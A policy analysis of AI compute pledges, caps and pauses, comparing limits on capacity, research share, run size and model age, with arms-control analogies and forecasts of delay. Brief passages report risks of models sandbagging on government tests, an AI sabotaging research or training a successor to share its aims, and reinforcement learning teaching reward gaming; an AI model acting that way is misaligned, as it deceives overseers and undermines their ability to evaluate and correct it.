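The group acknowledges that publication could also make the safety work less useful, because researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's best code and algorithms for fear of giving them away. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do no harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and allow exceptions to publication for code that reveals a model's design. The safety minimum could rise to 25% once the rules worked. But if the customer minimum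 stayed at 70% during the trial, a developer could use up to 25% of its compute for capabilities research. After a year, that would be 500,000 chips, only 24% below the baseline.

Work for customers can also serve the developer's own research. An outside company could use the developer's model to generate training data and send it back, or the developer could train on its customers' conversations. The group proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on any data they retain from serving customers. Someone would then have to check that the customers are real and that nothing they produce returns to the developer as training data.

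Even published safety research would help capabilities somewhat. The group assumes in its forecasts that this help is worth another 5% of compute. The effective research share is then 10%, so the developer gets back to its old level after 2.7 years instead of 3.7. Dean and Larsen's later proposal is stricter. It counts any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if the work also makes models safer. They admit that many borderline cases remain and that a company could misclassify work without intending to deceive.

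The AI Futures Project recommends that the government test the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum percentages accordingly. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. To hold the invented developer at 100,000 research chips while its capacity doubled every year, the government would have to halve the 5% each year.

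A percentage cap on research compute lets research grow as the developer expands, unless the cap is zero. As a temporary measure, the group proposes that developers use 100% of their working compute for outside customers and leave the rest idle. It thinks this simple rule would need little preparation. Under it, the invented developer could double its capacity and still have no chips for research, including safety research. The group would like an exemption for safety but thinks that would complicate enforcement. It also sees two main loopholes. Companies could generate training data in advance and store it, and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

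### A cap on the size of a training run

Suppose the developer promises not to carry out any training run above 10^27 FLOP. If each chip delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP a second, its 660,000 research chips can complete a run of that size in 44 days. After capacity doubles to 1,320,000 chips, the same run takes 22 days. If the chips did nothing else, they could complete 8 such runs a year before the doubling and 16 after it. None of these runs exceeds the limit, so the developer can use every new chip and still keep its promise.

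A cap on the size of training runs appeals to regulators because it affects few companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) points out that only developers with millions of dollars and specialized hardware can reach such sizes, so a threshold spares small firms and university researchers. It also warns that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute needed for an advanced model, and recommends treating a threshold as a filter. A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve, and it may be too high to matter from the start. A cap of 10^27 FLOP, for example, would be more than ten times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used.

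Even under a cap that covered every stage of training, the step from GPT-4o to o1 would have added little to the compute counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that further training and longer thinking raised the score on a set of hard science questions from 48% to 77% with a small amount of extra compute.

An evaluator would have to measure all the compute that went into a model. Otherwise the developer could stop a run at 9×10^26 FLOP, call the result a finished model, and start a new run from it. The evaluator would also have to know about every site where a large run could take place.

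Some proposals combine a cap with other rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international coalition led by the United States and China to restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. Restricting research addresses part of the cap's weakness because it limits work on algorithms that would let a smaller training run match a larger one.

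### A halt to pretraining for a set time

The developer might promise to do no pretraining for six months. It can double or triple its capacity in that time and still keep the promise, as long as it runs no pretraining jobs. The promise needs no baseline and no division of research into types, and its end date is clear. Of the five limits that permit expansion, this is the easiest to judge for someone with access to the company's records of what its chips did.

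This limit restricts only one kind of work. The 660,000 research chips remain available for reinforcement learning, experiments and AI research agents. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) warns that delaying only training runs creates a "software overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods and apply them all at once when training resumes, which could cause a sudden jump in capability. Rivals could also steal the methods before the developer uses them.

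A pledge not to start new pretraining runs should also state the smallest training job that counts and whether further training of an existing model is allowed. Otherwise, a developer might continue pretraining an existing model on new data, or train small models to test a method, and say that neither is a new pretraining run.

### The six results side by side

| Limit | Research chips allowed after one year | Does the developer comply? | What an evaluator has to measure |
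|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity frozen at 1,000,000 | Up to 1,000,000 | No, once it runs the new chips | Total capacity, including rented chips |
| R&D compute halved | 330,000 | Only if R&D falls to 16.5% of the new total | R&D compute on the pledge date and now |
| R&D share halved to 33% | 660,000 | Yes, with R&D compute unchanged | Current division of compute, including idle chips |
| R&D share of 5% | 100,000 | Only after an 85% cut, which growth undoes in about 3.7 years | The same, and which research counts |
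| Cap on run size | No limit | Yes, with twice as many runs possible | All compute that went into each model |
| Six-month halt to pretraining | No limit | Yes, whatever it builds | Every pretraining job and its dates |

The measurements overlap more than the table shows. Lifland argues that nearly every such limit requires an outsider to verify both how many chips a developer has and what it does with them, because the simplest way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. For a capacity freeze, the evaluator doesn't need to know how the chips are used but still has to find them all.

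### Limits on the models that do research

The AI Futures Project also proposes letting developers use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Because this limit does not count chips, the invented developer could comply while doubling its capacity and keeping 66% of it on research. It could use the new chips to run twice as many copies of an old model.

Besides slowing AI progress, the rule would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would also usually get new models before the developer's own researchers, who currently get them first. The group adds that the rule would have less effect if AI research didn't speed up dramatically, so people who doubt that a speed-up is coming have less reason to object.

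Nine months is one of several suggestions. Westover mentions six months, and Amodei proposed starting with 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal and welcomes it as a start. The proposal would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that improved its models in small steps could argue that none of them had to wait. In the forecasts, Lifland generously assumes that every improvement would have to wait.

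A rolling age limit has the same weakness as a share limit, because the models it allows improve every month. Westover also suggests a fixed version that bars developers from using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. That rule would become stricter as the best available models improve, just as a fixed compute limit becomes stricter as capacity grows.

Auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too easy to game. Lifland points out that a developer could also get around the rule by having a newer model do the research as an apparent outside customer, or by using a competitor's model.

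### Moving compute only after a threshold

IFP's proposal would leave the invented developer alone for now. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a developer passed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from that work. The developer could instead use them to serve customers and build new applications, or for research that makes automated research safer or society better able to withstand AI's effects.

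The amount has not been set, so there is no figure to compare with the developer's 660,000 research chips. Doubling the chips to 1,320,000 would be fine below the thresholds, but above them it would depend on guidelines that do not exist yet. IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write these guidelines with advice from developers, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capabilities and safety research, and how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies.

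In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set five criteria for any policy because IFP is unsure how dangerous automated research will be. A policy should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if the risks prove small. It should also not disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. A capacity freeze fails the second criterion because it would slow the spread of existing AI. A cap on R&D compute does better on this criterion because the developer can use the new chips to serve customers.

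The proposal depends heavily on good measurements. IFP wants developers to publish how they divide compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers, and how much of their experimental compute goes to experiments that AI designed. It would keep this reporting voluntary because it wants legal disclosure requirements to focus on how companies manage risk. A company approaching a threshold could therefore withhold the most relevant numbers.

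Westover argues that it is hard to believe a company that says it will stop once things become dangerous, and that a sudden halt might leave too little time to coordinate with other countries. He is criticizing plans under which outside auditors must accept a company's argument that its model is safe, but his objection also applies to IFP's thresholds. IFP accepts that even with these thresholds, research under its form of pacing "might still involve much faster improvements in AI capabilities than today".

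## Whether building capacity during a pause breaks the promise

Of the six limits, only a freeze on capacity forbids a developer from adding chips, and no leading developer has promised one. So a developer that keeps building while it pauses training has usually kept its promise. Many critics know this and object anyway, because a company can follow the wording of a promise and still make it worthless. Both sides have serious arguments, but some steps in each are much weaker than others.

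### The case that building is compatible

The companies' case starts from a short argument:

1. A promise forbids only what its words cover.
2. A pledge to pause training covers training.
3. A company that orders or installs chips is not yet training a model.
4. Ordering or installing chips therefore does not break the pledge.

Critics mostly dispute the first step. People who hear "pause" picture a company standing still, and a company that lets them believe this is partly responsible for their disappointment, as Holden Karnofsky conceded about Anthropic's old pause clause. Amodei can easily answer this criticism, because he wrote in September that pacing would not halt even training. Readers who knew that can hardly complain in December that Anthropic is still building data centers.

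The argument holds, but it doesn't explain why a company that intends to hold back wants more chips. The company's defenders can point to customers, safety research, old contracts and the conditions in the pledge.

Customer demand is the most obvious reason to add capacity during a pause. Daily Tribune's *Anthropic chases more computing muscle* (2026) relays a New York Times report from Anthropic's developer conference, where Amodei said that the company had expected to grow about tenfold in the year but might instead grow eightyfold, which he called "too hard to handle". A company growing that much faster than planned would run short of chips even if it never trained another model.

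Critics can respond by citing Anthropic's own accounts, in which research made up about 71% of the growth in compute spending in the year to mid-2026. Defenders can answer that those figures predate any pause, and that a developer with a training run on hold may divide its new chips quite differently. But a company that wants credit for doing so should publish the new division. Even then, demand justifies only as many chips as customers will use with existing models.

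Safety research needs chips too, because researchers have to run models to study them. According to The Indian Express, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. But a pause frees chips for this work without any purchase. Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and gives 4% of them, roughly Anthropic's share, to safety research. That is 40,000 chips. If the developer postpones a pretraining run that would have used 100,000 chips and gives those to the safety researchers, they have 140,000, three and a half times as many as before.

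Some safety work hardly uses chips. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends a long slowdown, one participant argued that compute is "basically useless" for the theoretical research they trust most, and that the less of it the world has, the better. Staff may also be scarcer than chips. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, as part of the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment. Defenders of expansion can still point out that a model's filters and monitors need more compute as more people use it. But that compute is part of serving customers, so safety research adds little to the case for expansion.

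Old contracts are a better excuse, at least for deliveries that the developer can't refuse. Critics reply that a developer doesn't have to train on the chips it buys. It can leave extra chips idle or rent them out, as SpaceX did when it let Anthropic run Claude on Colossus 1. But a pause does little good if a competitor rents the chips and trains an equally powerful model on them.

If the pledge depends on what rivals do, as Anthropic's June 2026 statement did, the developer can also say that the pledge does not apply yet. Tech Trenches called that statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals will always refuse. This is a criticism of the pledge's value and doesn't show that building capacity breaks it.

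thezvi suggests a way to find out whether such a condition is sincere, taking up a request by the writer Scott Alexander. Amodei should state whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would not, then his objection is to pausing as such, and what rivals do is beside the point. A company that did want the condition to come true would also prepare for it, for example by asking suppliers for the right to delay deliveries if governments agreed on a limit.

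### The case that building defeats the pause

Critics can accept most of this and argue from what a pause is for:

1. A company that promises a pause promises to give up some progress.
2. It gives up little if it ends the pause early or quickly recovers the lost progress afterward.
3. More chips make it likelier that the company will do one or the other.
4. A company that adds chips therefore takes back part of what it promised, even if it keeps to the words.

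The dispute is over the third step. The simplest reason to believe it is that developers can move chips from customers to training at will, and outsiders may not learn of the move for months, but a developer could do this before it expanded. With 660,000 research chips, it can finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks, so it could already complete several such runs during a six-month pause. The new chips mainly increase how much it could train if it cheated.

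Pretraining needs a great many chips with fast links between them, so a developer that serves its customers from a dozen scattered sites can't quickly turn those sites into one training cluster. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because much of it is inference, which can run on the machines that serve customers. Chips bought to serve customers are therefore a modest threat to a promise to halt pretraining, but a serious threat to a promise to halt all training.

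### What take-or-pay contracts reward

Critics also argue that fixed payments push a developer to use its chips. Whether they push it to *train* depends on its customers, as an example with invented prices shows. A developer rents 500,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each. Six months is about 4,380 hours, so the rent comes to

500,000 × 4,380 × $2 = $4.38 billion.

Suppose no customers want these chips. If the developer can cancel the contract, a six-month pause saves it $4.38 billion, and breaking the pause makes financial sense only if the training is worth more than that. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer owes the rent even if it pauses, which removes its main financial reason to do so. Training then makes financial sense if it is worth more than the electricity and staff it requires.

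Now suppose that customers would pay $3 an hour for the same chips. If the developer takes the chips away from them to train a model, it loses

500,000 × 4,380 × $3 = $6.57 billion

in sales. It loses this amount under either kind of contract, so the training has to be worth more than $6.57 billion in both cases. Take-or-pay terms change the incentive only for chips that customers would otherwise leave idle.

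Critics are therefore right about a developer that has bought more chips than its customers need, but mostly wrong if customers are waiting for capacity. A developer orders chips before it knows how much demand there will be. If demand falls short during a pause, it will have idle chips and unpaid bills, and the obvious way to win customers back will be to train a better model.

That last pressure exists even when every chip is in use. A company that has promised its suppliers larger payments each year needs its revenue to grow each year. Its existing models may provide that growth for a while, since many businesses have barely begun to use them. But if a rival releases something better, the company loses customers and still owes the payments. Large fixed commitments therefore make a long pause much harder, though they make a short one only slightly harder.

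### The restart and the rivals

A larger stock of chips lets a developer make up for lost time when the pause ends, by finishing the delayed run sooner or by training a larger model than it had planned. Defenders of building capacity during a pause reply that this jump is dangerous only if safeguards have not improved in the meantime. If the developer has to satisfy outside evaluators before each larger step, extra chips shorten the time between tests, but the developer still has to pass them. This is a good reply if the pause ends only when someone outside the company judges that a condition has been met. If the pause ends on a set date, the developer can then immediately start the largest run its new chips allow, whether or not safeguards have improved.

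Rivals also infer a company's plans from its chip orders. They will give a contract more weight than a statement about restraint, because the contract can cost the company billions and the statement costs almost nothing. Outlook India reported in September that xAI, whose owner had just endorsed Amodei's argument, had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. A competitor who read both pieces of news would probably have planned for a race.

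A reasonable counterargument is that a developer may be willing to pause only because it has spare chips it could use to catch up if a rival cheats. Rodriguez explains that the fear of cheating is growing because, once AI can do all the work of AI research, a rival could complete several months' worth of research during another company's one-month pause. A reserve of chips makes that risk easier to bear and may discourage rivals from cheating.

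But every company can reason this way. Each then builds a reserve, sees the others building theirs, and concludes that it needs a larger one. Amodei concedes a version of the problem when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. A developer could reduce the damage by publishing what its new chips will do during the pause, and by negotiating contracts that it can suspend if its rivals agree to stop. The exits that news reports describe in Anthropic's contracts concern notice periods, defaults and buildings that may not be ready in time, rather than an agreement among rivals to stop.

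### Pause advocates who would keep building

People who want a far longer slowdown than any company has offered disagree about chips. The AI Futures Project would let construction continue. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account by a contributor to the *AI 2040* scenario, describes a deal in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both countries can audit. Companies keep training models there under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people give it.

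One reason to keep building is to prevent the deal from collapsing, which Alexander considers the greatest risk of going too slowly. He points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and in the scenario growth gives people a reason to support the deal. Americans receive a dividend tied to the amount of compute, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for steep deflation. Many economists would find the economic growth behind these sums incredible, but a much smaller dividend would also give people a reason to support the deal.

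Another reason is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can control ideas, so the scenario's governments try to hold back better algorithms and let most progress come from added compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, report that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centers that countries could declare, and that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

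Building also makes hidden chips matter less. Alexander gives the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the monitored stock then doubled every year for five years while the hidden 1.5% stayed the same, the hidden chips would be

1.5 ÷ (98.5 × 32 + 1.5) ≈ 0.05%

of the total. A government that cheated would be far behind the legal projects. It would be in a much better position if everyone else had stopped building.

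Critics of the plan fear what happens to the monitored chips if the deal fails. Zvi's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026) relays the researcher Tom Davidson's worry that they would be "dry tinder", a danger the AI Futures Project also sees in a long slowdown. The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction, which is modeled on nuclear deterrence, to address this. But in the discussion of Zvi's article, a defender of the plan, citing the group's own modeling, put the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at around 50%. With odds that high, it matters a great deal how many chips exist when the deal collapses.

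A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion who had worked on the scenario favors either a shutdown or a variant of Plan A with far fewer chips. In the variant, governments would heavily restrict the chip supply instead of trying to stop algorithms from improving. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, and the participant thinks this alone could add 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another reader noted that holding back algorithms while adding chips makes any algorithmic breakthrough more consequential, because whoever made it could run it on far more hardware.

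### Pause advocates who would control the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a stricter plan. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using existing AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, a threshold 100 times higher. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward.

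The strictness follows from how MIRI sees the danger. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. A single violator would be enough, so the drafters can't rely on a developer's word about what its chips are for. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors who can't be sure of recognizing forbidden work at least need to know where all the chips are.

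The AI Futures Project and MIRI propose different plans mainly because they expect a pause to end differently. The AI Futures Project wants to use the chips within about a decade, for supervised research that makes the next step safe. MIRI's halt lasts until development can proceed without the risks, however long that takes, and every chip added in the meantime is one more that a government could seize for a forbidden run. Still, one of the scenario's authors replied to a critic that a full shutdown might be better than Plan A.

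Neither plan justifies a company expanding on its own terms. Plan A allows new data centers because foreign auditors are inside them and a shared ceiling limits what anyone trains there. A developer that cites Plan A to defend its own construction would have to accept similar audits and limits on training.

### Unfinished silos and an unfinished reactor

Proposals for AI treaties borrow from arms control. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* bases its provisions on historical precedent, and Scher makes the same comparison. Two older agreements are especially relevant because they had to deal with construction already under way.

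The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on May 26, 1972, limiting their nuclear missile launchers for five years. In Article I, both countries undertook "not to start construction of additional fixed land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers" after July 1, 1972, but each could finish the silos it had begun. This mattered mostly to the Soviet Union. By the American count, the United States had 1,054 launchers and was building no more, while the Soviet Union had 1,618 in service or under construction. Article III treated submarines similarly, starting from the number "operational and under construction" on the day of signature.

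A rule about starting construction has practical advantages. Satellites can spot a new excavation, and neither government had to abandon a half-finished silo. To limit what a country could put into a finished silo, Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, and an agreed statement allowed them to enlarge a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15%. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads each and together added thousands over the next five years, without building any silos that Article I prohibited.

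The other case is a heavy-water reactor that Iran was building near Arak, which could have produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. In the Joint Plan of Action of November 24, 2013, an interim deal with six world powers, Iran announced that it would not make "any further advances of its activities" there. A footnote specified that for the next six months Iran would not commission the reactor, bring fuel or heavy water to the site, produce or test more fuel, or "install remaining components".

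Three days later, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told parliament that construction at Arak would continue, though he also said Iran would install no new equipment. The US State Department replied that Iran might build roads or ordinary buildings at the site but could not work on the reactor itself. The two positions were compatible under the footnote's wording, although Zarif's announcement had sounded as if Iran was already going back on the deal. Outside experts found a more serious gap, because Iran could make the missing components elsewhere and install them after the six months ended.

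International inspectors later reported that Iran had installed no major components while the plan was in force. Under the full 2015 agreement, Iran removed the reactor's core vessel, filled it with concrete and agreed to a new design. The list in the footnote settled the argument that the general phrase "further advances" had started.

A developer could use both agreements as models for a better pledge about compute. It could promise to place no new orders after a stated date but still take delivery of earlier ones, as under SALT. It could also list the steps it will not take during a pause, such as connecting new racks to a training cluster. The gap at Arak would reappear if the developer could still sign a contract during the pause for chips that arrive the week after it ends.

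### Where the comparison with chips fails

The SALT rule worked partly because the unfinished silos added little to a large existing force. Chip contracts, by contrast, extend years into the future. Only about 8% of what Anthropic owes falls due in the first twelve months, so a rule that let it finish everything it had ordered would let it grow to many times its present capacity.

The use of chips is also harder to judge. A missile silo has one purpose, and a reactor like the one at Arak produces plutonium whatever its owner wants it for, so the six powers could argue about the reactor without first settling Iran's intentions. Chips can be used entirely to run existing models for customers, which brings no new model closer, or entirely to train a new one. The building looks the same from above in both cases.

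Installing a reactor's parts takes months, and inspectors can watch it happen, whereas a developer can assign a rack to other work with a software command. An evaluator who learns of the change after a month may be too late, since a large developer can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a week.

Iran and the two superpowers also got something in return for accepting limits, and could drop those limits if the other side cheated. A developer that pauses alone has no such agreement with its rivals, and it can usually rewrite its own policy.

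### A three-part test

An evaluator who has to judge a particular expansion can ask three questions:

1. Do the words of the pledge cover capacity, orders or construction?
2. Does the expansion defeat the purpose the developer gave for the pledge?
3. Has the developer kept the ability to hold back?

If the wording of the promise covers the expansion, the developer has broken it, however good its reasons were. Few pledges cover it, because most mention only training or the pace of progress. The evaluator should give a specific list more weight than a general phrase, as at Arak.

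An expansion that defeats the stated purpose of a pause makes the promise worth little, even if the developer keeps it. The purpose has to come from the developer's own statements, because a critic could otherwise invent one that any data center would defeat. In September, according to The Indian Express, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Chips that let Anthropic recover that time would defeat this purpose, even if it used none of them during the slowdown. His reasons for the November delay were narrower: better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. New chips do no obvious harm to alignment work over six weeks, but they can harm security, because each new site that runs a model holds another copy of its weights to guard.

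A developer's ability to hold back depends partly on how it orders compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how investment could grow in tenfold steps, with a decision at each step about whether to continue. Buying this way lets a developer stop at the next step, an option it gives up if it signs for a decade of compute at once. It also helps if someone outside the company can see how it uses its chips.

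Whether a developer can keep its promise also depends on whether it can afford to pause. Suppose it owes $40 billion a year in fixed payments, its existing models bring in $30 billion a year after other costs, and it has $5 billion in cash. It falls short by $10 billion a year, so it could pause for only six months before running out of cash, even if the safety work took longer. If the same models brought in $45 billion a year, it could keep its new chips out of training for as long as customers were content with the old models.

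## How much a pause slows development when capacity keeps growing

A developer can keep its promise to pause and still lose very little time. During the pause, more chips arrive and researchers find ways to train the same model with less computation, so the postponed run goes faster once it starts. To find the actual delay, an evaluator has to subtract the time recovered from the length of the pause. How much time the developer recovers depends on which activities the pause covered.

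### A 100-day run that starts 42 days late

Suppose a developer planned a training run of 100 days and starts it 42 days late. Its capacity doubles every seven months, or about 213 days, as the world's total has done since 2022. If the run gets its share of the new chips, it starts with

2^(42 ÷ 213) ≈ 1.15

times as many as it would have had. It then takes 100 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 87 days. The developer recovers 13 of the 42 days and finishes 29 days late.

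Better algorithms shorten the run further. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), combined many tests into a single scale of ability and compared how much training compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score. They estimated that the amount falls about sixfold a year. Over 42 days that is a gain of

6^(42 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.23,

and the run takes 100 ÷ (1.15 × 1.23) ≈ 71 days. The developer now recovers 29 days and finishes only 13 days late.

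Longer runs recover more of the delay. With the same growth rates, a 30-day run recovers only 9 of the 42 days. A 145-day run recovers all 42, so the developer finishes on the same day it would have if it had started on time. This result depends on the assumption that a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. In practice a developer can add chips partway through, which helps the run that started on time more than the late one, so a delay sets the developer back somewhat more than calculated here.

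The developer could also use the gains to train a better model. If it keeps the run at 100 days, it finishes the full 42 days late, but the model gets the equivalent of 41% more training compute. The developer would then go six weeks without a new model and end up with the same model it could have begun training on the later start date without a pause.

### If research slows down too

The result of 71 days assumes that research continues at full speed during the pause. The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

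| During the 42 days | Length of the run | Days recovered | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips, no research | 100 | 0 | 42 |
| New chips, no research | 87 | 13 | 29 |
| No new chips, research at full speed | 81 | 19 | 23 |
| New chips, research at half speed | 79 | 21 | 21 |
| New chips, research at full speed | 71 | 29 | 13 |

In this example, continued research recovers more time than the new chips do, so a critic who looks only at a developer's data centers would miss the larger part of the recovery. Stopping research also has a longer effect than the table shows, because the developer's methods are 42 days behind when research resumes and stay behind for every later model.

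Most real pauses fall between the rows. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wrote in a note to his November essay that smaller-scale research had continued during Anthropic's delay and would offset some of the delay but by no means all of it. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work should also slow research a little, even if every remaining experiment goes ahead.

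The sixfold figure may also overstate how fast pretraining methods improve. Ho and colleagues measured the ability of finished models, so their estimate can include gains from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, which don't shorten a pretraining run. If pretraining methods improve by less than sixfold a year, a delayed pretraining run recovers fewer of the lost days.

### How much of the progress comes from algorithms

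Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that some models Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP in 2026 advanced the frontier. Grok 4 had taken about five times that much compute the year before, and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would more than cover the difference.

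The same report quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. Anthropic is buying chips on a huge scale, so it has an obvious interest in persuading people that chips matter less than they think. But McCandlish concludes that regulation should start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual threshold, and he expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

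Some of Anthropic's gains, like OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1, came without better pretraining. By Kaplan's figures, which IT之家 reported, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. A six-week halt to pretraining in 2024 might have barely slowed either company.

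A pretraining pause would probably slow a developer more now. OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* links losses below 0.8 to the emergence of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. How much a pause slows a developer therefore depends on where its gains are coming from at the time. A pause can also change where they come from. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody wanted.

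Compute still matters. Anthropic spent about two-thirds of its compute budget on R&D in the first half of 2026. A large developer can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in days, so final training runs of that size can account for only a small part of that spending. Much of the rest goes to experiments and to AI systems that do research, so the dispute is about how much compute those need.

### Thirty-six innovations and two caps

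Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it takes to develop algorithmic innovations. He cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP and a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and needed only a brief test.

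He then asked which of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. They could have developed about half if no one had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The result was also about half with a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A pause in training is very mild compared with these caps. Barnett found that the compute needed to develop the more compute-intensive innovations grew about 2.5-fold each year, and projected a median of 10^24 FLOP for 2028. A developer with 660,000 H100-equivalents for research, each delivering 4×10^14 useful FLOP a second, could perform that many operations in about an hour. If it postponed one large run, it would still have ample compute for such experiments, and the delay might even free some.

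But the catalog includes only successful ideas and the experiments reported in their papers, so it misses failed ideas and much of the later testing at full scale. It also omits secret methods at companies like Anthropic and innovations in reinforcement learning. Barnett counts each innovation equally, but losing half of the ideas could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully, so the caps might have blocked fewer ideas than he counted.

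He also used an older estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year. At that rate, the 100-day run takes 77 days and finishes 19 days late, compared with 13 days late at the sixfold rate.

### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They studied the time horizon of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes half of the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate.

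Their theory connects the two in three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments. In the long run their efficiency grows at λ ÷ β times the rate at which experimental compute grows, where λ measures how much experiments help and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
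3. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g,

where γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute.

The growth rate of the time horizon is a constant multiple of g, the growth rate of compute, so halving g halves it too. An eightfold increase in the time horizon takes three doublings, or 21 months at the old rate. If compute grew half as fast, it would take 42 months.

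To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, though it flattened somewhat at the top. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families. Adjusting for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data improved the fit to about 95%. They consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

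They then used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that can do month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays are long because the slowdown lasts for years. A pause of a few weeks barely changes the long-run growth of compute, so the forecast gives no reason to expect a short pause to cause a large delay.

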